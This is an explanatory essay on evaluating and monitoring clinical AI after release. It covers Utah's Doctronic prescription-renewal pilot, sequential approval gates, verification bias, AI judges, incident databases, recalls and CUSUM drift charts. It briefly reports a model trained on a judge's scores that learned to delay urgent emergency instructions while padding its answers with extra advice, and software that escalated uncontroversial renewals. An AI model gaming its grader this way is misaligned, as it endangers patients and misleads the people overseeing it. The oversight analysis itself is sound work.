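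Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on each one. The number of renewals they reviewed is missing, so the rate of flagged renewals is unknown. It would be 2.2% (upper bound 3.4%) if they reviewed 600, and 6.5% (upper bound about 10%) if they reviewed 200. Counting only cases in which both physicians objected probably also misses some unsafe renewals. If each physician independently notices 60% of unsafe renewals, both will notice only 36% of them, and 13 joint objections would suggest about 36 unsafe renewals in total.

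The absence of reported harm is weak evidence of safety at this scale. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch, reported no known serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Even with complete follow-up, 600 patients without a serious injury would leave an upper bound on the rate of serious injury of 0.5%, or one patient in 200. Physicians were also checking the renewals, so the result gives little information about what would happen without their review.

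Doctronic was still in the first stage in July. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that physicians were reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. It is unclear whether it has done so since.

### The dispute over the pilot

The medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because doses may need changing and patients may have developed new side effects or interactions. A patient who keeps renewing without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that patients'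 medical histories have often changed when he sees them after six months. He was particularly worried about blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They offered to share data with the board and stressed that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

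The physician's approval is a good reason to let the first stage continue, but not to start the second, in which approval comes too late to stop a renewal. The American College of Physicians (2026) later asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Much of the dispute is about patient information the software lacks. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably include test results, new diagnoses or notes from a recent hospital stay. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to health records compulsory. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record too. Busy clinics approve them in batches, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without asking a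 doctor. A strict rule could also shut out some of the 22% of adults in Utah who have no primary care provider. Patients who can't get their drugs may also be harmed, and the memo cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year.

The office admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because past records matter most in long-term treatment. As a compromise, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but still serve those who declined.

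One argument the office made for the compromise was that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo it proposed requiring blood test results before renewals of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, and of three drugs that prevent clots. It also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The Inquirer later reported that the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. These changes probably made the pilot safer, but they also suggest that the original list wasn't as cautious as the office had claimed.

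Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and two colleagues made a similar criticism in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. According to Nonalgorithmic, they found no evidence in the public documents that the software has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, although some listed drugs, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. They were also concerned that responsibility was spread across the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient, and that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages. The office had proposed in May to exempt renewals under the pilot from that cap.

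The criticism about missing data seems the most serious, because the gates can't resolve it. A practical test would use patients who agree to share their records. A physician would decide each case twice, first with only the information the software had and then with the full record. If the full record changed 6 of 300 approvals to refusals, we would estimate that about 2% of renewals that looked safe were not, with an upper bound of 3.9%. Patients who share their records may differ from those who don't, but this estimate would still be much better than none.

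Zach Boyd, who runs the office, made the opposite complaint, that the software often escalates uncontroversial decisions, according to the story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The May data partly support him, since physicians didn't endorse 31% of its escalations. A gate that counts only unsafe renewals would reward this caution, because software that escalated every request would pass easily but save no time.

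### New pilots and outside evaluators

In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots, along with agreements that allow University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test AI tools and report their findings. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the work, and Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) describes a network of them. Outside evaluation could fix one of the main weaknesses of the Doctronic pilot, provided the evaluators see the original cases rather than the companies' summaries.

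One of the new companies, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI writes new prescriptions, though only for eight topical acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, prescriptions for the next 400 in weekly batches after they are issued, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

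A first stage with no failures at Nolla would leave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, compared with 1.2% after 250 patients. A 3% bound seems reasonable for creams whose likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be far too loose for a blood thinner.

The other two pilots are August AI, which will renew long-term medicines, and Expect Fitness, which will plan pelvic floor exercises. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that licensed clinicians will initially review Expect Fitness's exercise plans and check August AI's refills before patients receive them. According to HealthDay, both companies need written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight. This prevents oversight from being reduced automatically after a fixed number of cases, but it leaves regulators to decide when the results look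 good enough.

### Why the timing of a decision matters

A regulator who chooses when to stop testing can almost double the chance of approving bad software. The earlier tests of a 1% limit allowed no failures in 299 cases, one failure in 473 or two in 628, and software exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing each. If the regulator applies all three in turn and accepts the first pass, the chance of approval rises to 9%, and with no limit on the number of checks the software would eventually pass.

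Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on quality control for the American military during the Second World War, developed a test that allows a decision after every case. The regulator names a good failure rate and a bad one, such as 0.2% and 1%. The test then tracks how many times more probable the results are if the software is good than if it is bad. This ratio starts at 1. After each case it changes as follows:

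- A case without a failure multiplies the ratio by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008.
- A failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2.

The regulator approves the software if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to one-tenth. Software with no failures reaches 20 after 373 cases, and each failure adds about 200 more. Two failures in the first 115 cases are enough for rejection.

If the software fails 1% of the time, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler playing a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play. The chance of ever approving the software is therefore at most 5%. The chance of rejecting software that fails 0.2% of the time is at most 10%. The drawback is that approval takes 373 cases instead of 299 when there are no failures.

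Wald's test gives a yes or no, but a regulator may also want a running estimate of the failure rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each case, constructed so that there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The designer first decides which failure rates to make the intervals most sensitive to. One version, aimed at rates averaging about 0.2%, gives this upper bound after *n* cases without a failure:

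1 − [0.05 × 500/(500 + *n*)]^(1/*n*)

The bound is 1.35% after 250 clean cases and 0.41% after 1,000, compared with 1.19% and 0.30% for a single analysis scheduled in advance. If the designer guesses badly, the bounds become wider but stay valid. Like the other calculations, these methods assume independent cases, and they can't correct for failures that reviewers miss.

### A better gate

A gate for prescription renewals could keep Utah's three stages but change what reviewers count and when each stage ends. The numbers below are suggestions, and a regulator might reasonably choose others.

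Independent physicians should review the first cases using the patient's full record, and decide before they see the AI's answer. If a physician disagrees with the AI, a second physician decides whether the AI failed. To measure how many failures reviewers miss, the regulator includes some renewals it knows are unsafe. If reviewers catch 80% of these, a true failure rate of 1% will appear as 0.8%, and 0.2% will appear as 0.16%, so Wald's test has to use the lower figures.

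The table gives the resulting rules. The last column applies once the software issues renewals without prior review, and its count restarts from that point.

| Failures found | Remove prior review once this many cases are complete | End the attempt if they occur within | Restore prior review if they occur within |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 466 | – | – |
| 1 | 718 | – | – |
| 2 | 969 | 144 cases | 36 cases |
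| 3 | 1,220 | 395 cases | 287 cases |
| 4 | 1,471 | 647 cases | 539 cases |

If 1,500 cases don't lead to a decision, prior review continues. Each group of drugs needs its own count, since good results with allergy tablets show very little about blood thinners. The regulator should also set a minimum share of suitable requests that the software must handle itself, so it can't pass by escalating everything.

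The table covers inappropriate renewals of any severity. For those that could kill or seriously injure someone, a 1% limit is much too high. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 cases without such an error, and at fewer than 70 completed renewals a month, Doctronic would need almost four years to collect them.

Testing with scripted patients is faster. Clinicians could write 299 requests in which renewal would be dangerous, for example because the patient has started a drug that interacts with the old one or describes signs of internal bleeding. If the software escalates all 299, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such dangers. If 1% of real requests involve such a danger, the rate of dangerous renewals would then be below 1 in 10,000. This estimate holds only if the scripted cases are as difficult as real ones, so some should include patients who leave out important facts. If only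 a blood test would reveal a danger, the software should have to check a recent result before renewing the drug.

In the second stage, physicians would review every renewal within two days, and the software could issue only a 30-day supply. A mistake would then usually last days or weeks rather than three months.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets either side end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it contains no result that automatically brings prior review back. Officials who have publicly defended a pilot may be slow to admit that it is going badly, so the rule should take effect without a fresh decision from them. I would restore prior review in any of these situations:

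- The failures reach the limits in the last column of the table.
- A single renewal causes serious harm, or reviewers judge that it easily could have.
- The developer changes the model, or the software loses access to a source of patient data.
- Reviewers catch fewer than 60% of the unsafe renewals slipped in to test them.

Software that fails 0.2% of the time has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching the limits in the table by chance. If the failure rate rose to 5%, reviewers would find the third failure after about 75 cases on average. At a failure rate of 1%, it would typically take about 500 cases to restore review. A long run without failures would also delay the response if the software later got worse, so the count needs to restart periodically, or the regulator can use an alarm chart designed for this purpose.

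At Doctronic's current volume, physicians would need more than seven months to complete 500 reviews even if they checked every renewal, and about six years if they checked 10%. The third stage should therefore begin only when the monthly sample is large enough to reveal a problem within a few weeks, rather than after a fixed number of patients.

The company also needs enough physicians on call to restore review within a day, or patients could run out of medicine while they wait. Physicians should check the renewals issued since the last satisfactory review and contact anyone at risk. Before the software could regain its autonomy, the developer would have to explain what went wrong, and the software would then have to pass the whole gate again on new cases.

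## Collecting evidence after release

After release, a system may produce thousands of outputs a week without anyone learning which were wrong. Researchers in a trial can give every patient the reference test, but hospitals can rarely afford to in routine care. They have to gather correct answers from several sources, each of which misses some kinds of failure.

### Where the correct answers come from

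| Source | What the hospital learns | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Whether the patient had the disease or suffered the predicted event | Errors in patients who recover anyway, go to another hospital or fall ill after follow-up ends |
| Random audit | How often the software fails in ordinary use | Rare failures outside the sample, and errors that the reviewers also make |
| Audit aimed at risky cases | How the software fails where staff already expect trouble | Failures in cases that look routine |
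| Clinician overrides | Which outputs clinicians rejected | Errors that clinicians accept, and all errors in cases they never see |
| Complaints and incident reports | Failures that alarmed someone | Failures that nobody notices or connects with the software |

Later outcomes are the most convincing evidence when hospitals record them reliably. The American College of Surgeons built its surgical risk calculator from the records of 1,414,006 patients, which include deaths and complications. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of a task where the data already contain the right answer. But outcomes can take years to appear. If software discharges a patient with a slow-growing cancer, the hospital may need a cancer registry to learn of the missed diagnosis, and by then it may be using a different version.

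A random audit is faster but has to be large to find rare failures. If 10 of 10,000 cases a month end in a severe failure, reviewers who check a random 5% have a 60% chance of seeing none of them.

Overrides show only the errors that clinicians notice and act on. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which doctors find a triage tool unhelpful and ignore it. Nobody files a complaint, so the manufacturer never learns that the tool doesn't work.

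Incident reports also depend on someone recognising the failure. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guide for British hospitals, gives an illustrative case in which software moves abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list but doesn't assess children. A radiographer sees an abnormality on a child's scan but tells nobody, assuming the software will prioritise it. Several hours later, a radiologist finds bleeding in the child's brain. An audit of the scans the software had assessed would not have included this one.

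### Why reviewing only flagged cases gives the wrong rate

Verification bias occurs when the software's output affects which patients get the reference test. In the earlier skin-cancer example, 10,000 referrals would include 600 cancers. The software would flag 570 of them and label the other 30 benign. If dermatologists examine only the flagged patients, the software appears to have found every cancer.

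Suppose the hospital also examines a random 10% of the 6,610 patients with benign labels and finds three cancers. Each sampled patient represents ten, so the hospital estimates that the software missed 30 cancers and had a sensitivity of 95%. With only three cancers in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 87% to 99%.

The same method works when reviewers check a larger share of some groups than of others. The next table uses invented figures for software that renews 10,000 prescriptions, 100 of them unsafely. Reviewers check every renewal that a pharmacist has queried, 20% of the other renewals for high-risk drugs and 5% of the rest.

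| Group | Renewals | Unsafe | Reviewed | Unsafe renewals found | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Queried by a pharmacist | 500 | 50 | 500 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Other high-risk drugs | 1,500 | 30 | 300 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Routine | 8,000 | 20 | 400 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1,200 | 57 | | 100 |

If the hospital reviewed only the queried renewals, it would find 50 failures in 500 cases, a rate of 10%. Dividing those 50 failures by all 10,000 renewals would give 0.5%. The true rate is 1%, so checking only flagged cases can make the software look much worse or much better than it is. Adding the other two groups without weights would still overstate the rate, giving 57 failures in 1,200 reviews, or 4.75%.

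The weight is 1 divided by the probability that reviewers selected the case. A routine renewal had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so a failure in that group counts as 20 failures. The weighted failures add up to 100, or 1% of renewals. This works only if every case has a known chance of selection above zero. If reviewers never look at routine renewals, weighting cannot account for the 20 failures among them. If they pick whichever cases seem interesting, the chances of selection are unknown and the weights can't be calculated.

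A large weight also makes the estimate sensitive to chance. The audit has a 36% chance of finding none of the 20 routine failures, in which case the estimate for that group is zero. Even if it finds one, the 95% upper confidence bound for the group is about 95 failures. A simple random sample of 1,200 renewals would estimate the overall rate almost as precisely, with a standard error of 0.27 percentage points compared with the audit's 0.22. But it would find only about 12 failures instead of 57, so the developer would have far fewer to learn from.

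Weighting can't correct for failures that reviewers see but don't recognise, so the hospital should still test its reviewers with known unsafe renewals, as in the gate suggested earlier.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

Software that predicts events can distort the evidence of its own accuracy when its warnings help prevent those events. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and that the software warns doctors about 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Its sensitivity is 80%, and 40% of its warnings are correct.

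| Events prevented among the 80 patients | Warned patients who deteriorate | Apparent share of correct warnings | Apparent sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 80 | 40% | 80% |
| Half | 40 | 20% | 67% |
| 90% | 8 | 4% | 29% |

When a warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted harm, the warning looks like a false alarm in the patient's records, so better treatment makes the software appear less accurate. Retraining the software on these records could harm patients, because the records would train it to rate those who most needed a warning as low risk. The next version might stop warning about them.

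Treatment also interferes with checks on calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns an 80% probability of disease to each of 100 patients when only 30 have it. No single case proves an error, but the results for the whole group show that something is wrong. Group results can also mislead when the device predicts a future event that doctors can prevent. If treatment prevents half of the events, perfectly calibrated predictions of 80% will be followed by events in only 40% of patients.

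A wrong prediction can appear correct if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment. Suppose software labels 100 patients as certain to die, though 40 would survive with full treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment and all 100 die, the software appears to have been right every time.

Data from a silent trial avoid this problem, because doctors treat patients without seeing the warnings. After release, experts can review the records up to the moment of each warning, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether the patient needed attention. Their judgement is less objective than an outcome, but the records they review predate any treatment the warning prompted. Withholding some warnings at random would give the clearest evidence, but this is hard to justify once doctors have good reason to think the warnings help.

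To learn whether the software benefits patients, a hospital should compare the total number who deteriorate with and without it. If treatment prevents half of the events among the 80 patients, that total falls from 100 to 60, even though the software's apparent accuracy also falls. The hospital could make this comparison by introducing the software in randomly chosen wards first.

### Language models as judges

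Clinical notes and advice take a lot of work to check because there is no single correct paragraph to compare them with. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, one company's software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. At five minutes per note, checking them all would take more than 2,000 clinicians working full time.

Many developers use an AI judge, a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. Clinicians write the criteria and grade a small set of examples, and the judge then grades thousands of outputs. The judge's scores can also supplement a small number of expert labels, as a later section explains.

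To check an AI judge, several clinicians independently grade the same outputs as the judge, using the same criteria and without seeing its scores. The developer has to finalize the judge's model and instructions before this check. In one audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Clinicians don't always agree either. In a study of 124 urology consultations, three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore separate questions of fact, such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, from questions on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether a note is complete enough. Experts can settle the questions of fact and check the judge's answers against theirs,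 but for the others they can only show whether its answers fall within the range of clinicians' opinions.

A judge can agree with clinicians on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. Suppose a judge grades 100 notes, passing five unsafe ones and rejecting five safe ones. It agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes. If 50 of the notes were unsafe, it caught 45 of them, but if only five were unsafe, it caught none.

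Real judges have shown this weakness. In an evaluation of software that advises on children's care, judges that were asked for only a pass or fail verdict passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, eight judge designs detected false additions to notes well but were little better than chance at noticing removed facts. Some of this evidence comes from preprints, so the exact figures may change, but it is plausible that judges would miss removed facts because a note can read well without them.

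A judge that only measures performance can give a misleading score without affecting anyone's care. Once a team uses the scores to choose a prompt, retrain a model or block outputs, the judge's mistakes can reach patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge catches 90% of false additions but only 10% of omissions:

| Per 1,000 notes | False additions | Omissions | Total errors | Errors the judge finds |
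|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt A | 40 | 20 | 60 | 38 |
| Prompt B | 10 | 80 | 90 | 17 |

The team would choose prompt B, which makes 50% more errors. Repeating this selection could make omissions steadily more common while the scores improved. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a model trained on a judge's scores learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. In another, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and 13.1 according to a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

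A judge placed in the live pathway blocks bad notes before they enter the record, but its scores can't reveal the unsafe notes it misses. If 200 of 10,000 notes are unsafe and the judge blocks 160 of them, patients are much better off, but the other 40 still enter the record. To find such notes, clinicians have to review a random sample of those the judge passed, without knowing its verdict. They should also review some that it blocked, since wrongly blocking a correct note can delay care. If the judge breaks down, switching it off would let through all 200 unsafe notes instead of 40, so the hospital needs a tested replacement.

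When an AI judge has guided a change, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing the change on cases that played no part in choosing it. Clinicians would compare outputs from the old and new versions against criteria fixed in advance, without knowing which version produced each output. For broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse, they recommend a prospective trial in the intended workflow. This testing would remove some of the savings from using an AI judge, but without it the same judge would be used both to guide a change and to confirm that it was an improvement. In one review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no validation by human experts.

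### What radiologists ask hospitals to do

The Royal College of Radiologists divides monitoring between manufacturers and hospitals. Manufacturers must by law monitor their products across all customers. Each hospital department should name someone to lead its own monitoring, with help from clinicians, physicists and IT staff, and report regularly to the clinical director. The department also keeps a list of its AI products and software versions, which British law requires for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation.

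The guidance covers whether staff use the software as intended, whether it processes every relevant scan promptly, and whether its findings are correct. Staff should report incidents, including near misses, through the hospital's own system and to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, without relying on the manufacturer to do so.

Departments set their own audit frequency and sample size according to clinical risk, so they should check software that looks for urgent conditions more often than software with less serious consequences. They should be especially watchful after any change to the AI, the scanners or the image-processing software. At one breast-screening site, a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of examinations that the AI flagged, to nearly 50%.

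The College sets out two ways to audit software that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. In the simple audit, staff review every X-ray that the AI flagged and count how many flags were right. This gives the positive predictive value but can't identify missed cases.

In the fuller audit, a program searches the radiologists' reports for pneumothorax, and experts review the X-rays on which the AI and the report disagree. This finds cases that the AI missed and the radiologist reported, but counts a case that both missed as a correct negative. The measured sensitivity can therefore change with the radiologists' behaviour. Suppose there are 100 cases and the AI misses 15. Before launch, radiologists working without its output report 10 of the 15, so its sensitivity appears to be 85 out of 95, or 89%. After launch, they rely on the AI more and report only five of the 15. Its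 apparent sensitivity rises to 85 out of 90, or 94%, because the radiologists catch fewer of its misses. Reviewing a random sample of the X-rays that both called normal would correct this.

Letting hospitals decide how often to audit avoids wasting effort on low-risk software, and the College doesn't want monitoring to cancel out the time that AI saves. But one hospital may have too few cases to learn much. To show a miss rate below 5%, it would need to find that the AI had caught 59 out of 59 cases. If 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, finding 59 cases would mean establishing the right answer for about 5,900 X-rays. The College encourages hospitals to share audit results and runs a registry that shows which other hospitals use the same product. Pooling audits seems necessary for rare conditions, provided that the hospitals use the same methods and software version.

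### Who must report failures

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties, but individual clinicians and patients report voluntarily.

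The European Union requires manufacturers to have a surveillance plan and report serious incidents within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and serious threats to public health. Manufacturers of higher-risk devices must also update a safety report at least once a year. Great Britain strengthened its surveillance rules for manufacturers through regulations made in 2024. Hospitals there must manage the clinical risks of the software they deploy under the NHS standard DCB0160.

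American reporting duties don't cover every clinical AI system, because some software falls outside the legal definition of a device. A 2016 law excludes software that gives clinicians recommendations based on medical information, as long as it doesn't analyse images or signals and clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation. In its January 2026 guidance on decision support, the FDA said it would also not enforce device rules on software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An assistant that suggests treatment from a doctor's notes might avoid FDA review, but DERM and IDx-DR would not, because they analyse images. If a tool is outside the FDA's rules, the main evidence about its failures may come from a hospital's own monitoring.

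Plans to collect evidence after release are uncommon, even for authorised devices. Of 692 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 2023, only 62 (9%) had a prospective study for post-release surveillance in their published approval documents.

### Recalls

In the United States, a recall can be a correction, such as a software update, or a removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them by November 2024. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

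Recalls tended to come early, with 79 of the 182 (43%) in the first year after clearance. This could partly reflect how new many devices were, but the pattern remained when Lee and colleagues accounted for different lengths of follow-up. They estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about 40% of the five-year risk fell in the first year. Hospitals should therefore monitor most intensively just after release.

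Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The share recalled was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one.

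However, the gap narrowed once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the intervals were wide and overlapped. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that they separated stand-alone software, which had a recall rate of 2.1%, from software combined with hardware, which had a rate of 12.1%. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference. Better validation before release may well prevent some recalls, but these studies don't show how many.

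### What incident databases leave out

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports in the FDA's incident database that concerned AI devices. Most involved two products, one that identifies bacteria and one that measures blood glucose. These counts don't show that the two products are the most dangerous, because their manufacturers may report more diligently. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate failure rates from it.

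The reports also lacked basic details. None gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether the person reporting it was a health professional. The database listed two deaths, but nothing in the text of either report indicated that the device was at fault. In another case, software appeared to have missed a patient's heart disease, but the company investigated and attributed the error to an analyst.

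Other studies report similar findings. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports, all about 36 devices, which made up 5.2% of the devices it covered. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports, 16% of which described actual harm, and notes that there is no single estimate in the literature of AI-related harm relative to use. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues found that most regulators' databases don't mark which devices use AI, so researchers struggle to find the relevant reports.

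Under-reporting is probably severe, although Babic and colleagues say its extent is difficult to estimate. In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the regulatory consultancy Hardian Health found no incident reports or recalls for 244 stand-alone AI products on the American market. It argues that radiologists see these products make mistakes but don't report them. Its search may have been incomplete, since the data from Babic and colleagues include two reports in a category where Hardian Health found none.

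Even so, two reports would be very few. Suppose that the 244 products together read one million scans a year, 5% of the scans show the disease, and the software misses one case in ten. That would be 5,000 misses a year. If radiologists caught 90% of them and 10% of the remaining 500 led to serious injury, there would be about 50 serious injuries a year to report.

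## Detecting a rise in the failure rate

A hospital that audits its software every month will see the number of failures go up and down by chance. If 100 audited cases contain one failure in March and three in April, the software may have got worse or the increase may be due to chance. It can take months to tell which, and the right response depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of drift

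Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as older patients or a new scanner. Suppose the share of patients over 70 rises from 20% to 40%. If the software fails in 1% of both age groups, its failure rate stays at 1%. If it fails in 0.5% of younger patients and 3% of older ones, the same change raises the overall rate from 1% to 1.5%.

Label shift is a change in how common the disease is. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, 60 patients had cancer, and software with 95% sensitivity missed three of them. If 120 of the 1,000 had cancer, the software would miss six at the same sensitivity. Its positive predictive value would rise from 17% to 30%, so a hospital that tracked only that figure would think the software had improved.

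Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the correct answer. Suppose 3% of prescription renewals go to patients who take a particular pair of drugs, and new research shows the combination is dangerous. The requests look the same as before and the software keeps approving them, but its failure rate rises from 1% to about 4%. No test of the inputs can detect this, so someone has to judge the outputs against the new research.

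### The control chart

A control chart plots each month's failure rate against a limit, usually three standard deviations above the normal rate. With 100 audited cases a month and a normal failure rate of 1%, the limit is just under 4%, so four or more failures in a month raise an alarm. If the failure rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once every 54 months. If it doubles to 2%, the average wait for an alarm is seven months.

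The chart is easy to read, but it treats each month separately. Three failures every month for a year would be triple the normal rate, yet the chart would never raise an alarm. Many hospitals don't use even this kind of chart. Of 1,488 charts that 30 English hospital boards used to follow quality and safety, only 6% had limits showing how much variation to expect by chance.

### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total, so evidence from one month carries over to the next. It suits the problem that the prescription-renewal gate left unsolved, where a long run without failures could delay the response if the software later got worse.

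The hospital chooses the normal failure rate, *p*₀, and a rate it wants to detect, *p*₁. Each audited case then changes the total:

- A failure adds ln(*p*₁/*p*₀).
- A correct output adds ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)], which is negative.

If the normal failure rate is 1% and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 2%, each failure adds 0.69 to the total and each correct output subtracts about 0.01. The total never falls below zero. *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgeons, explains that this lower limit lets the chart respond quickly to a decline even after a series of good results.

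The table follows an invented audit with an alarm threshold of 3.

| Failure occurs at case | Correct outputs since the last failure | Total before the failure | Total after it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 59 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 29 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 130 | 39 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 19 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 49 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 220 | 19 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 240 | 19 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

The alarm comes at case 240, early in the third month. The control chart would not have raised an alarm, because there were two failures in the first month and three in the second.

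A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real ones slower. The next table gives approximate averages for the same chart.

| Threshold | Cases to a false alarm (rate stays at 1%) | Cases to an alarm if the rate is 2% | Cases to an alarm if the rate is 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2,000 | 350 | 80 |
| 3 | 6,800 | 590 | 120 |
| 5 | 58,000 | 1,100 | 200 |

With 100 audits a month and a threshold of 3, the hospital waits about six months on average for an alarm after the failure rate doubles, and gets a false alarm about once every six years. This is only slightly better than the control chart, but the difference can be much larger. In simulations of doctors who ordered unnecessary bone scans, *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found that a control chart took an average of 23 quarters to detect a change, while a CUSUM chart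 took 6.7. A chart that gives recent results more weight than old ones took 5.5.

Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, tried the method on births at a hospital in Bristol. They counted babies in poor condition five minutes after birth, normally 0.60% of those born to first-time mothers. Their threshold gave a false alarm after 1,730 births on average and took 710 births to detect a rise to 0.90%. Raising the threshold by half would have increased these figures to 4,420 and 1,300. They accepted the more frequent false alarms because a less sensitive chart could have let the hospital return to its earlier, higher rate unnoticed.

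### Allowing for difficult cases

A hospital that starts to receive more difficult cases may get alarms even though its software is as good as before. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* reports three simulated scenarios. In two of them, a chart designed to give a false alarm every 400 cases gave one every 270 to 300 when it did not adjust for differences in case difficulty.

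Risk adjustment replaces the single normal rate with an expected failure probability for each case. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of failure, a correct output subtracts 0.01 from the running total when the expected probability is 1% but 0.10 when it is 10%. A failure adds 0.68 in the easier case and 0.60 in the harder one.

However, a chart adjusted for case difficulty can give no alarm while more patients suffer failures. If a hospital's share of difficult cases doubles, the overall failure rate may exceed its limit even though the software does as well as expected on each case. The hospital should therefore keep an unadjusted chart too.

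### Rarer failures and larger audits

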